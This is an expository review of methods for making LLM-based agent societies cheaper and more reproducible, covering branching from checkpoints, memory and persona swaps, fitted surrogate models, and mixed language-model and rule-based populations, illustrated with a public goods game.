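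The ten worlds ran for about 700 hours in total. The researchers kept the model fixed by running a local copy of Qwen3.5-122B. They did not fix random seeds, so the worlds diverged through chance differences in the model's answers and the timing of the agents' turns.

At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the software saved each agent's persona, memory, conversation history and settings. The researchers loaded copies of the agents outside the world and gave them personality tests. The original agents never saw the questions, so the tests couldn't influence them. Experimenters could also give copies memory quizzes, or ask a copy what it would do if Ben stopped contributing, without suggesting the idea to the original agents.

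In all ten worlds, the agents contacted many others at first, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting once the two had been in contact in seven consecutive hours. The average world had about 81 such pairs out of a possible 1,225.

Of 37 measures of the society, 32 were stable across the ten worlds. The standard was fairly loose, since a measure passed if its standard deviation was less than 0.71 times its average. Most did much better, with a median ratio of 0.17 among the 31 measures the researchers show. The five that failed describe how strongly agents prefer partners similar to themselves, such as those from the same region. Their averages were close to zero, which made the standard very hard to meet.

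Individual relationships were much less predictable. The table compares the number of pairs that formed lasting relationships in several worlds with a baseline in which each agent keeps its number of partners but the partners are chosen at random.

| Worlds in which the pair formed | Observed pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53 |
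| At least 4 | 23 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2 |

Twenty-three pairs formed in four or more worlds, about twice as many as chance would produce, so some agents seem to suit each other. But 370 pairs formed in only one world, and in a typical world, nearly half of the lasting pairs did not form in any of the other nine. A researcher with a single run could easily invent a reason for a friendship that was mostly luck.

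Similar personalities did little to predict which pairs would last. Pairs in which both agents had expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact lasted at 1.24 times the average rate. However, knowing this added almost nothing to a prediction based on how much the two had talked in those hours.

### Swapping memories and personas

Experimenters can also use checkpoints to give one agent another agent's memory. Alisch and colleagues did this to separate the effects of persona and memory. In an extra world, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave its memory to copies of 20 ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also did the reverse, combining the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory.

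The researchers tested the copies on 40 tasks and measured each copy's distance from the center of the ordinary agents, scaled so that the authoritarian agent's greatest distance was 1.

| Persona | Memory | Distance from ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues describe both swaps as moving an agent about 60% of the way to its donor. The shift is 59% for memory and 53% for persona when measured from the ordinary agents' average of 0.19. The slightly larger shift for memory was statistically significant, but all 20 comparisons used the same authoritarian donor, and another donor might reverse the difference.

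The researchers also restarted the world with swapped agents, and in these tests they moved the conversation history along with the memory. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting by the end of the original world. An ordinary agent given the authoritarian agent's memory and conversations took no actions in the next 24 hours, compared with 49 when it kept its own.

A cooperation experiment could use the same method to find out why an agent became a free rider. If a fresh agent with the free rider's memory also stops contributing, the history is enough to explain the behavior. If it keeps contributing, the persona probably matters as well. The experiment would need several donors and repeated decisions, for the reasons above.

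### Results that did not carry over

Alisch and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten worlds run by another model, Llama 4 Scout. Its agents also formed lasting pairs, but the same pairs did not recur across worlds more often than expected by chance. Eleven pairs formed in three or more worlds, compared with 21 expected, and none formed in four or more. An effect as large as Qwen's would have produced about four pairs that formed in four or more worlds, so ten worlds gave a reasonable chance of detecting it.

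The effect of emotions at first contact disappeared too. In the first Llama world it had looked even stronger than in Qwen's, at 1.39 times the average rate, but over all ten worlds it was 1.04 times. If the researchers had stopped after one world, they would have reported a successful replication.

The average agent had lasting contact with 39 of the 49 others under Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 under GLM-4.5-Air, each tested in one world. With so many partners, asking which pairs are special makes little sense. Three other collections of personas, each tested in five worlds with the original model, did not show recurring pairs either. This is weaker evidence, because a five-world test would usually have missed the effect in the original society too.

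The researchers tested the memory and persona swaps with only one model. The agents also had nothing to gain or lose, so the study provides no direct evidence about how reproducible cooperation is. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task or scarce resources to keep more contacts.

### What ten branches save

Ten separate runs of the running example take 10,000 rounds. Running one society to round 800 and then starting ten branches of 200 rounds each takes 800 + 10 × 200 = 2,800 rounds, which is 72% fewer.

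The saving in tokens is smaller if agents read the full record, because every branch repeats the later rounds, which have the longest inputs. The shared part takes 1.6 billion input tokens and the ten branches take 0.9 billion each, for a total of 10.6 billion. Ten separate runs would take 25 billion, so branching saves 58%. Branches that start at the same time can also share one cached copy of the record up to round 800.

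The price is that all ten branches inherit the same luck. Suppose the experimenter wants to estimate the average contribution at the end of a run. Let P be the number of separate starting histories and B the number of branches from each. Write σp for the standard deviation between histories and σc for the standard deviation between branches of the same history. The variance of the estimated mean is

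σp²/P + σc²/(PB).

Adding branches reduces only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.10 (10 percentage points of the agents' coins), ten branches of one history give a standard error of √(0.01 + 0.001) = 0.105, compared with √(0.001 + 0.001) = 0.045 for ten separate runs.

| Design | Total rounds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 history, 10 branches | 2,800 | 0.105 |
| 2 histories, 3 branches each | 2,800 | 0.082 |
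| 3 separate runs | 3,000 | 0.082 |
| 7 histories, 2 branches each | 8,400 | 0.046 |
| 10 separate runs | 10,000 | 0.045 |

For this purpose, three separate runs are better than ten branches of one history and cost almost the same. The most efficient number of branches per history is

B = (σc/σp) × √(shared rounds / rounds per branch),

which is √(800/200) = 2 in this example. Even then, the gain over separate runs is small.

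An experimenter with only one history might not notice the problem, because the ten branches differ from each other by σc alone. The usual calculation then gives a standard error of 0.10/√10 = 0.032, less than a third of the true value. Branching earlier reduces this underestimate, because the branches have more time to drift apart, but it also saves fewer rounds. Ten branches from round 200 would take 8,200 rounds.

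### Comparing treatments from a shared past

Branches are much more useful for measuring the effect of a change. To test whether contributions rise when agents can fine free riders, an experimenter could run ten branches from the end of round 800, five with the new rule and five without it. All ten start with the same friendships, grudges and balances, so chance events in the first 800 rounds can't explain a difference between the two groups.

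The standard error of the difference is √(0.01/5 + 0.01/5) = 0.063, and the experiment takes 2,800 rounds. With separate runs, the variation between histories remains, so the experimenter would need ten runs with the rule and ten without it to reach the same precision, a total of 20,000 rounds, or about seven times as many.

Experiments still need several changed branches and several control branches. Zhang and colleagues argue that any difference between a changed branch and a control branch in SocioVerse2 comes from the change alone, because the two have the same history, population and seed. This is true of the average over many branches, but in a single pair, part of the difference can come from run-to-run variation in the model's output after the split, as it did in the tests by Luan and colleagues.

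The result also applies only to the history that the branches share. Fines might restore cooperation in a group with one known free rider but start a feud in a group that is already divided. The experimenter can cover such differences by running five histories and starting two branches from each, one with fines and one without. This takes 6,000 rounds, still less than a third of the number needed for separate runs. If the effect itself varies between histories with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average effect is 0.067, which takes the variation between societies into account.

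### Choosing when to branch

Experimenters will be tempted to branch at dramatic moments. Li and colleagues observed five emergency planners using WhatIf. Three of them made changes, ran the simulation, inspected what had gone wrong, then went back and branched to try something else. This is a sensible way to look for ideas, which is WhatIf's purpose, but it gives a biased estimate of whether an idea works.

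One reason is that extreme moments tend to pass by themselves. Suppose the average contribution varies randomly and independently each round around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of 800 rounds will be around 38%. An experimenter who branches there and introduces fines will probably see contributions return to about 70% in the next round, even if the fines do nothing. A control branch from the same round would reveal this, because its contributions would recover too.

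Even with a control branch, the moment chosen for branching may not be typical. Fines may work better in a crisis than in an ordinary week, so an estimate from branches started in a crisis would apply only to crises. The experimenter can avoid this by setting the branching rounds in advance, such as every 200th round, or by drawing them at random. If the question is about crises, the experimenter can instead set a rule in advance, such as "branch the first time contributions fall below 50%".

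Trying many branches and reporting only the best one also biases the results. If ten equally good policies get one branch each, with a standard deviation of 10 points between branches, the best will appear about 15 points better than average. The experimenter should run new branches of the winning policy before reporting its effect.

### Parts of the world left behind

One of the swaps by Alisch and colleagues shows how incomplete state can affect relationships. Two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, exchanged memories and conversation histories but kept their personas and accounts. Mary had been Leonard's closest partner, and in the unchanged run she sent his account 574 messages. After the swap, she stopped writing to his account and sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn's, which now had his memory.

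But Leonard's old account, now with Jacquelynn's memory, sent 272 messages, all to Mary. It still followed her on the public feed because the swap did not include follow lists. The agent was only answering the posts that the software showed it, but its messages could be mistaken for loyalty that survived a loss of memory.

The most direct way to test whether a checkpoint is missing state is to restore it unchanged and compare the first prompts with those from the same point in the original run. They should match word for word. Comparing the agents' decisions is less informative because these can differ even when the restoration is perfect.

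Agents with their own computers, like those in the AI Village, have far more state to copy, including open programs and half-finished files. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a running environment with its programs, memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share everything that neither has changed, which saves time and memory. In a test with chip-design software, making a copy took 1 second instead of the 87 seconds needed to save the program's state and load it again. This saves computing time but not tokens, and it would hardly matter for a public goods game whose whole state is a few megabytes of text.

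Even a perfect copy of the computer leaves out services that run elsewhere. If two branches use the same email account, each will receive replies to the other's messages. In a replay, a recorded message that an agent saved a file on a website does not put the file back, as Luan and colleagues point out. Experimenters need simulated versions of these services, or a way to reset them. They can't reset people, and Wang and colleagues warn against using a recording of someone's past decisions to infer how that person would respond to something new. A branch of the Village's fundraiser could include the emails donors had already sent, but not how they would have replied to a different appeal.

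Agents may also notice the gap between saving and restoring. If an experimenter saves a society in March and starts a branch in June, the agents can infer from the computer's clock, the news and the dates on unanswered messages that three months have passed. As with a jump in simulated time, an agent could blame its partners for not replying when they had no chance to. Giving every program simulated time, as SCLATE does, corrects the clock but not live websites. If the experimenter starts the control branches in March and the treatment branches in June, the agents' reaction to the gap will look like an effect of the treatment, so both sets of branches should start at the same time and with the same access to the outside world.

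## Replacing agents with small fitted models

When one society is split into ten branches, each branch still needs a language model call for every decision after the split. Replacing the agents with a small fitted model removes those calls too. The experimenter asks the language model for decisions in a grid of invented situations, fits the small model to the answers, and then runs the society with this surrogate alone.

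In the running example, the grid could combine 11 values for the others' average contribution last round, 11 for the agent's own contribution, and three levels of recent free riding, which makes 363 situations. Collecting five answers for each takes 1,815 calls, or about 9 million tokens at 5,000 tokens per call, compared with 50 million for a run with a ten-round history window. The fitted rule might be "give 0.5 coins plus 0.9 times the others' average." Running that rule uses no further tokens, even for a million rounds.

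| Kind of surrogate | What it reads | Cost of extra rounds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with a few parameters | A handful of numbers | Almost nothing | Anything those numbers don't capture |
| Trained neural network | Dozens of numbers, such as a profile and recent opinions | Very little | Language, and situations missing from its training data |
| Statistical-physics model | Each neighbor's current choice and the kind of tie | Almost nothing | The content of messages, and usually the past |
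| Decision model | A text and a list of options | A low price per decision | Messages and written reasoning |
| Smaller language model | The same prompt as the original | A lower price per decision | Whatever the original model does differently |

Only the last of these can still write an apology.

### Seven steps from prompts to a fitted society

Itkin turned the few-parameter version into a general procedure and tried it on eight published simulations. The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is a GPT agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to consume. The procedure has seven steps:

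1. Classify what each agent sees and remembers. This predicts how the surrogate's error will change with the number of agents.
2. Check whether agents without any behavior of their own would produce the outcome of interest. If they would, reject that outcome as a test.
3. Ask a language model for decisions, using the simulation's own prompts and a small grid of situations.
4. Fit a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to the individual decisions.
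5. Calculate from the fitted rule how far the error can fall as the population grows.
6. Run the surrogate society at increasing sizes.
7. Compare the outcome with the published one, and the trend in the error with the prediction from step 1.

The fit in step 4 doesn't use the society's overall outcome, so the comparison in step 7 is still a real test. For EconAgent, Itkin paid $0.44 for 3,000 decisions by a DeepSeek model. The choice of inputs mattered more than the number of decisions. With fewer than four input variables, the surrogate missed its target no matter how many decisions it was fitted to, while with four, one or two thousand decisions were enough.

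### Results that coin flips can produce

Okun's law is the observation that an economy's output falls as unemployment rises. EconAgent reproduces this pattern whatever its households do, because it calculates output almost directly from the number of people at work. The correlation between output and unemployment is −0.918 in EconAgent, and it was −0.998 when Itkin replaced the households' work decisions with coin flips, so the correlation isn't evidence that the households behave realistically.

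The Phillips curve, which links low unemployment to rising wages, passes the same check. When Itkin fitted the surrogate to a rule that didn't make people more willing to work as prices rose, the curve vanished. A surrogate fitted to DeepSeek's decisions gave a correlation of −0.665, close to the published −0.619. But the original households ran on GPT, and two other models gave −0.78 and −0.84, so the near match could be luck. Itkin acknowledges that the strongest test, which would use each simulation's original models, has yet to be done.

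The correlation also depended on the prompt. When agents answered without written reasoning, it was −0.43 if the prompt described inflation plainly and about zero if it used stronger language. An experimenter who omits written reasoning to save money may therefore fit a surrogate to agents that behave differently from those in the planned experiment.

Cooperation studies also contain accounting identities. In a public goods game with a factor of 2, ten players who start with ten coins each together earn 100 coins plus the total they contribute. The correlation between a group's contributions and its earnings is therefore exactly 1, even if everyone contributes at random. The payoff rules also guarantee that free riders earn more than contributors in the same round. Reproducing either pattern is not evidence that a surrogate society is accurate. A drop in contributions after a defection is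 more informative, because random players wouldn't produce one.

### One shared record or many neighborhoods

Itkin's paper is mostly about the number of agents, not the length of the run. The easy case is when all agents respond to the same number, such as the group's average contribution. Each agent deviates from the fitted rule at random, and the deviations partly cancel, so the error in the average of N agents shrinks as 1/√N. If individual contributions scatter by 4 coins, the average of ten agents scatters by 1.3 coins and the average of 1,000 by 0.13.

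If agents see only their neighbors, the error need not shrink as more agents are added. Suppose each agent gives x²/10 coins when its neighbors gave x on average. Half the agents live among neighbors who give 10, and the other half among neighbors who give nothing. Both halves keep giving the same amounts, so the overall average stays at 5. A surrogate that replaces everyone with one average agent starts from x = 5 and predicts 2.5 coins for the next round, then 0.6. It predicts a collapse in giving, although giving among the original agents is stable. Simulating each neighborhood separately would help avoid this error.

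Itkin confirmed this with rules fitted to DeepSeek's decisions. When all members of a community shared the same mistaken view of the economy, adding communities reduced the error but adding agents did not. Using a separate average for each community corrected the error. This pattern held in 12 of 13 sets of answers from five companies' models.

When each agent misperceived independently, the number of agents at which the error stopped falling depended on how sharply the agents' responses curved. The error in consumption kept falling up to about 25,000 agents, but the error in work decisions stopped falling at about 29.

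Smallville shows how much the network matters. In the original simulation, news of a party reached 13 of the 25 residents. In Itkin's surrogate, it reached an average of 11.4 when each resident had about six acquaintances, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. However, Itkin had to guess the number of acquaintances, and increasing the guess from four to ten raised the result from about 7 residents to about 19.

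### How errors grow with the number of rounds

Itkin also derives a limit on how far a surrogate can drift during a run. Write ε for the largest error the surrogate can make in one round when it starts from the true state. Write L for the largest factor by which the surrogate's rule can stretch a difference between two states in one round. Each round multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after T rounds the error is at most

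ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or Tε if L is exactly 1. The table uses ε = 0.01, which is one percentage point of a cooperation rate.

| L | Largest possible error after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 26 | more than 10²⁰ |

A cooperation rate lies between 0 and 1, so an error limit of 1 or 26 is uninformative. Only the first row gives a useful limit, and the length of the run hardly affects that limit because old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added.

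These are worst cases, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. But a fitted rule tends to repeat the same error whenever the same situation recurs. Under the rule "0.5 coins plus 0.9 times the others' average", the group settles at 5 coins each. If the fitted constant is 0.6 instead of 0.5, an error of 1% of an agent's ten coins, the group settles at 6. The final error is 10% of the ten coins, the maximum under the limit.

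When L is 1, collecting more data is an inefficient way to limit the error. Keeping the error below 0.1 for 1,000 rounds would require an ε of 0.0001. Measuring a cooperation rate near 50% with a standard error that small takes about 25 million answers, or 2,500 times as many calls as running the full experiment.

The formula also counts random variation as error. In a group of ten, chance alone can easily move the average by more than one percentage point per round, so the limit is more useful for averages over many runs than for a single run.

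### Near a tipping point

L is above 1 near any tipping point in a society's behavior. For example, suppose a group that averages more than 5 coins climbs toward 10, and a group that averages less falls toward zero. If the next round's average near 5 coins is 5 + 1.05 × (current average − 5), any difference between two averages grows by 5% per round.

If the fitted rule is too low by 0.1 coins, its tipping point moves from 5 coins to 7. A group that starts at 6 coins then recovers when language models make the decisions but collapses when the surrogate does. The shift equals the error divided by L − 1, so it is 2 coins when L = 1.05 but only 0.2 coins when L = 1.5. Steeper tipping points are therefore easier to locate, although groups on either side of one separate faster. Itkin estimates that predictions of a single group's path are useful for roughly 1/log L rounds, which is about 20 when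 L = 1.05.

The grid of 1,815 answers would leave L uncertain. If answers scatter around the rule by 3 coins, the 95% margin of error for L is about 0.04, so an experimenter who estimated L at 1.02 couldn't tell whether the group has a tipping point.

A small fitted model worked well for Itkin in one repeated game, in which 16 simulated commuters choose between two routes every day. With a two-parameter rule fitted to DeepSeek's choices, travel time settled 4.7% above equilibrium, within the ±10% range that the original study found for most language models. The same accuracy may not carry over to cooperation experiments, because cooperation often reinforces itself, while traffic tends to correct itself as commuters avoid crowded roads.

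### Neural networks trained on recorded decisions

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* describes Light Society, which uses a small neural network as a surrogate for a language model. Its developers trained the network on the language model's responses to combinations of profiles and opinions. In the simulation, well-connected agents try to persuade others about a statement, such as that AI will cause mass unemployment. With 10,000 agents, the share holding each opinion changed similarly over time whether the surrogate or the language model made all the decisions.

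The surrogate then ran for 5,000 rounds on each combination of three statements and three starting patterns. In all nine runs, the share of each opinion settled into a narrow band. No language-model run of that length exists for comparison. A fixed random rule with three possible opinions usually settles this way, so the stability may come from the surrogate rather than from the agents it replaced.

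The surrogate society also varied much less from run to run. The largest variation was 0.006% of the average, compared with 0.34% when a language model handled half the interactions. But the surrogate runs had a billion agents, while the runs with a language model had a million. By the 1/√N rule, the larger population alone would reduce the variation by a factor of 32, and the observed factors were 38 to 56. Population size, rather than the language model, could therefore explain most of the gap.

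Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, adapted this surrogate to a task in which agents choose among five responses to news about a subway attack in each of eight rounds. They trained it on 8 million recorded calls from a full run with a million agents, then applied it to 10 million agents. In the last round, it matched the language model's choice for only 41% of them. The divergence between the two distributions of answers, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.264. Their own method, which keeps calling the language model for some agents, had a divergence of 0.094.

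Missing inputs probably explain much of the poor result. The adapted network received an agent's profile and the round number, but not its previous opinion or its neighbors' opinions. Its agents therefore couldn't influence each other, and the test is weak evidence about Light Society's original surrogate. With 10,000 agents and only 8,000 recorded calls, the divergence was lower, at 0.166, although those runs used a different language model. At the same size, a surrogate that also received each agent's previous opinion and was refitted every round reached a divergence of 0.017. As in EconAgent, the right inputs seem to matter more than millions of extra decisions.

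### Borrowing a model of magnets

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, adapted the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighboring atoms in a magnet align. In their experiments, 32 agents hold a yes-or-no opinion on a math problem or a political statement, and exchange short messages with friendly and unfriendly contacts for eight rounds. The probability that an agent's next opinion is yes is

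P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−(aF + bU + g))).

F is the sum of the friendly contacts' current opinions, counting yes as +1 and no as −1, and U is the same sum for unfriendly contacts. The weights a and b measure how strongly each group influences the agent, and g is the agent's own leaning, which depends on its persona and the question. El and colleagues fitted these values to changes from one round to the next.

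They then tested the surrogate on new questions, having it predict either the next round or the whole run from the starting opinions. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test | One round ahead | From the starting opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Four small language models | 75–86% | 61–77% |
| GPT-4o-mini on unfamiliar kinds of network | 85–98% | 60–89% |
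| 64 agents, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80–82% | 67–70% |

Accuracy fell markedly within eight rounds. Knowing who talks to whom also helped less over a whole run. For Gemma agents on new networks and math problems, the full surrogate scored 68.4% when run from the starting opinions, while a version that used only the community's average opinion scored 68.3%.

The surrogate did better on the mix of group outcomes. El and colleagues sorted communities into five types, such as those that kept their first majority and those that reversed it. The surrogate's shares of these types were off by about 3 percentage points on average for math problems and 5 for political statements, even though too many of its agents flipped back and forth. The mix is also a fairer target than a single community's outcome, because reruns of the same community with the language model often ended differently.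 These results call for some caution, because El and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents' first answers varied a lot.

They also used the surrogate to test 41 levels of randomness in the agents' choices, running 500 rounds at each. With 32 agents, this takes 656,000 decisions per community, which would be very expensive with language models. On average, the fitted communities had less randomness than the critical level above which they would stay undecided. Each run was more than 60 times as long as the data used to fit the surrogate. Extrapolating this far is less risky here than it would be elsewhere, since the original agents saw only the latest messages and had no long-term memory that the surrogate could fail to capture.

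### Agents that decide out of step

The timing of decisions can change the result even if the rule is right. Suppose two agents each copy the other's last choice, and one starts by cooperating while the other defects. If they choose simultaneously, they swap roles forever, but if they choose at different times, the first to move matches the other and neither changes again. An endless feud in the surrogate society could therefore come from the update schedule.

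El and colleagues also tested a version of their surrogate model for agents that update at different times. Each GPT-4o-mini agent reconsidered its opinion at random times, on average once every two rounds. Starting from the agents' initial opinions, the surrogate predicted 78% to 80% of later opinions on political statements and 65% to 66% on math problems, outperforming every simpler model in the comparison. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they use plain accuracy, which gives full credit for correctly predicting that an opinion will stay the same.

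### Decision models

A decision model reads a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models on human data. The data included five economic games, among them a trust game and a four-player public goods game.

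In the games, the four leading decision models came closer than the language models to the spread of human choices in 79 of 80 comparisons, but the language models matched typical human choices better in all 80. Random answers drawn evenly from the whole range matched the human spread better than Jev, one of the four decision models, and trailed the best by only 2.4% of the range. Much of the decision models' advantage in matching the spread may therefore come from variety alone.

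The cheapest leading model, from Perplexity, costs $0.02 per million input tokens. At that price, the running example with a ten-round window would cost $1, compared with $500 on Claude Fable 5.1 at full price.

However, Saxena and colleagues tested decision models as substitutes for people making one-off choices, not as copies of language-model agents in long runs. They also found that when they varied the wage gap between two jobs, decision models shifted smoothly from one job to the other, while language models switched abruptly. In a repeated game, a smoother response means a smaller L near the switch, so replacing language-model agents with a decision model could remove a tipping point.

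### False results from a fitted society

A surrogate can encounter situations that nobody asked the language model about. If the model's answers come from the first 50 rounds of a real run, in which agents gave 7 to 10 coins, the surrogate has no data on how agents behave when everyone gives 2. Zheng and colleagues point out that two decision rules can agree on every recorded answer and give opposite answers everywhere else. Fitting works only if similar situations lead to similar decisions. The software can log how often the society leaves the fitted range, so the experimenter knows where to collect more answers.

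A fitted model includes memory only if its designer adds it. If the model's only input is the last round, an offense directly affects its behavior for just one round. Itkin found that earlier interactions affected DeepSeek's attitudes about half as much as the current one, and that those more than a few interactions back had almost no effect, so a few extra inputs might be enough. But in the memory experiments by Liu and colleagues, some language models cooperated far less with 80 rounds of history than with ten, so a fitted model of their behavior would also need a count of old offenses.

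Language is harder to include in a fitted model. El and colleagues' surrogate records which side a contact is on, but not what the contact argues. A surrogate built the same way for the running example would treat a free rider who apologizes the same as one who gloats.

Averaging can also remove the few agents who make cooperation possible. Suppose ten agents can each contribute or not. The first always contributes, the second contributes if at least one other agent did so last round, the third if at least two did, and so on. This is a version of a threshold model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. If nobody has contributed yet, one agent contributes in round 1, two in round 2 and all ten by round 10. But nine of the ten would not contribute when nobody else has, so a surrogate that always picks the most common answer, as the adapted network did, never contributes. Drawing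 answers at random with the right probabilities would avoid getting stuck at zero contributions, but giving each agent its own fitted rule is safer.

Finally, a surrogate can't invent a new strategy. Language-model agents might start taking turns, propose a fine or agree to exclude someone, but a fitted rule can only select actions from its grid. If a surrogate society fails to cooperate for 100,000 rounds, language-model agents in the same position might still have succeeded.

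### Which cooperation results survive

Surrogates are best suited to estimating averages in a stable group, such as how much it contributes in the long run, provided L is well below 1 and the inputs cover what the agents respond to. Comparisons between conditions can be more reliable than the estimated levels themselves. A surrogate whose rule predicts 0.1 coins too much in every condition might overstate long-run contributions by a full coin and still show correctly that a larger pot factor raises them, as long as the experimenter collected answers for both pot factors.

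The share of groups that collapse is less certain, because it depends on where the tipping point lies. To test it, the experimenter can draw many random resamples of the 1,815 answers, refit the rule to each and rerun the society, all without new model calls. If the share ranges from 10% to 70% across these refits, the answers are not enough to estimate it reliably. This check measures only sampling error, so it would not detect a missing input, which would affect every refit.

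A surrogate rarely supports claims about particular agents or events, such as claims about who will defect first in a given group, whether an apology can end a feud, or how agents would word a new norm.

None of these studies replaced the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma or public goods game and compared the result with a full run. In Light Society, language models played the trust games, and the surrogate handled only opinions. For now, surrogates may be most useful for choosing which settings to run with language models. An experimenter could run thousands of fitted societies to find the pot factor at which contributions seem to collapse, then run language-model agents just above and below it.

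## Mixing language-model agents with cheaper ones

A simulated society whose agents all follow fitted rules can play 100,000 rounds, but none of those agents can apologize or propose a deal. Experimenters can keep some of these abilities by using language models for only part of the simulation. They can place a few language-model agents among rule-based ones, let similar agents share a model call, or alternate between simulating rounds in full and projecting how the society will change, which takes less computation.

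Most evidence on these mixtures comes from opinion simulations, where an agent usually loses nothing by misjudging others' opinions. Such errors may be serious in a cooperation game, because an agent that cooperates with the wrong partner lowers its own payoff.

### A language-model core

*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) simulated how 1,000 Twitter users reacted to events in each of three social movements. Language models played 300 "core" users, made up of the 100 most retweeted users and 200 active users from their networks. Each of the 700 ordinary users was represented by an attitude score between −1 (against the movement) and +1 (in favor). At each of 14 steps, a formula adjusted this score in response to other users' attitudes. In one of the five formulas tested, users moved toward a message only if it was close to their own view.

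Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt this design in SocioVerse2. They connect the two groups by giving each core user a "mirror agent" in the rule-based model. When the core user posts a message, the software scores its stance and intensity and overwrites the mirror agent's attitude with the result. Ordinary users then respond to the mirror agent as they would to any other agent. The simulation leaves out ordinary users' influence on core users because Mou and colleagues considered it slight.

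The table compares the simulated average attitude with the real one, averaged over the five formulas. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell together.

| Movement | Correlation, rules alone | Correlation, with a core | Formulas for which the core increased the error in the average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.04 | 0.66 | 4 of 5 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | −0.02 | 0.42 | 1 of 5 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.08 | 0.30 | 3 of 5 |

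Adding the core improved the correlation in all 15 combinations of movement and formula, but it made the average level less accurate in 8 of them. Mou and colleagues attribute the less accurate averages to the language models' tendency to take clear stances, which exaggerated support for the movements.

Some of the improvement may come from better information rather than better reasoning. The core agents could read news of real events, such as arrests at protests, while the formulas accept only numbers. The study also didn't include a run in which language models play all 1,000 users, so it can't show how much the 700 simple agents distort the result.

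The mixture needs 70% fewer calls than a full run with 1,000 users. With 10,000 users and the same core, it would need 97% fewer, since ordinary users require almost no computation until there are millions of them.

### Partners that can't bargain

One-way influence would be a serious flaw in a public goods game. Suppose three of the ten agents in the running example use a language model and the other seven follow a rule, each giving 90% of the group's average in the previous round. If the language-model agents can't see what the others give, they may keep contributing all ten coins each. The rule-based agents then settle at giving 7.3 coins each. Every round, a language-model agent earns 16.2 coins and a rule-based agent earns 18.9, but the language-model agents can't tell that they are subsidizing the rest.

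In a full run, they would probably notice and cut back. If all ten agents gave 90% of the previous average, contributions would halve about every seven rounds. The stable cooperation in the mixture would therefore be an artifact. Showing the core agents everyone's contributions fixes this particular problem, and is easy because contributions are already numbers.

The rule-based agents still can't negotiate. An offer such as "I'll give ten if you do" has no effect on an agent whose rule depends only on past contributions. These agents also can't take revenge in ways the programmer didn't include, such as spreading a rumor or persuading others to exclude someone, so free riding may look safer in the mixture than it would be among ten language-model agents. A language-model agent could also discover that its rule-based partners always forgive after one round, and exploit them every other round.

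The choice of core also determines who can lead. Mou and colleagues could identify influential users from real data, but in a new society nobody knows in advance which agents will be influential. Suppose one of ten agents would have proposed a rule that saved cooperation. A random core of three would include that agent 30% of the time. Ten runs with different random cores would have a 97% chance of including it at least once, but they would take as many model calls as three full runs.

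In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rules in ten classic rule-based simulations with language models. The gap between the two versions was widest in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives some reason to expect larger errors in games than in opinion studies. The gap was wide partly because the original players followed fixed strategies, so their scores hardly varied and any deviation counted fully toward the gap. They replaced whole populations, so the test doesn't show how a mixed group would behave.

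### Similar agents that share a call

When many agents are in nearly the same situation, the software can call the model once and use the answer for all of them. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, did this for 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, using AgentTorch software. They sorted residents into "archetypes" by the characteristics that appear in the prompt, such as age and income. For each archetype, the model answered questions such as whether to go to work. The software used the share of "yes" answers as a probability to draw a separate decision for each resident of that archetype.

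With K types, A possible actions and S samples per query, this takes K × A × S calls. Twenty types, two actions and three samples would take 120 calls, regardless of the society's size.

*Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TopoSim, a system that forms new groups of agents before each step. Agents can share a group only if they are similar in their position in the network, their current opinion, their resistance to changing it, and the opinions they see around them. TopoSim calls the language model for the most typical member of each group and gives everyone in the group the same new opinion.

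Zheng and colleagues' APS method, which outperformed a fitted surrogate in their tests, calls the language model for selected "prototype" agents in each group. Every other agent receives a weighted mix of answers from the prototypes most similar to it. Agents with unusual characteristics get their own call every round so that the majority's answers don't replace theirs.

| Method | Test | Reported saving | Reported error |
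|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million agents, one decision each per week | about 400 calls in place of up to 8.4 million | no full run for comparison |
| TopoSim | 50 to 500 agents, 10 to 80 rounds | 43% to 93% of tokens | mostly around 0.1 on measures of polarization, disagreement and clustering |
| APS | 10 million agents, 8 rounds | 381 times fewer calls | divergence of 0.094 from the full run's answers (0 is identical); 54% of agents matched |

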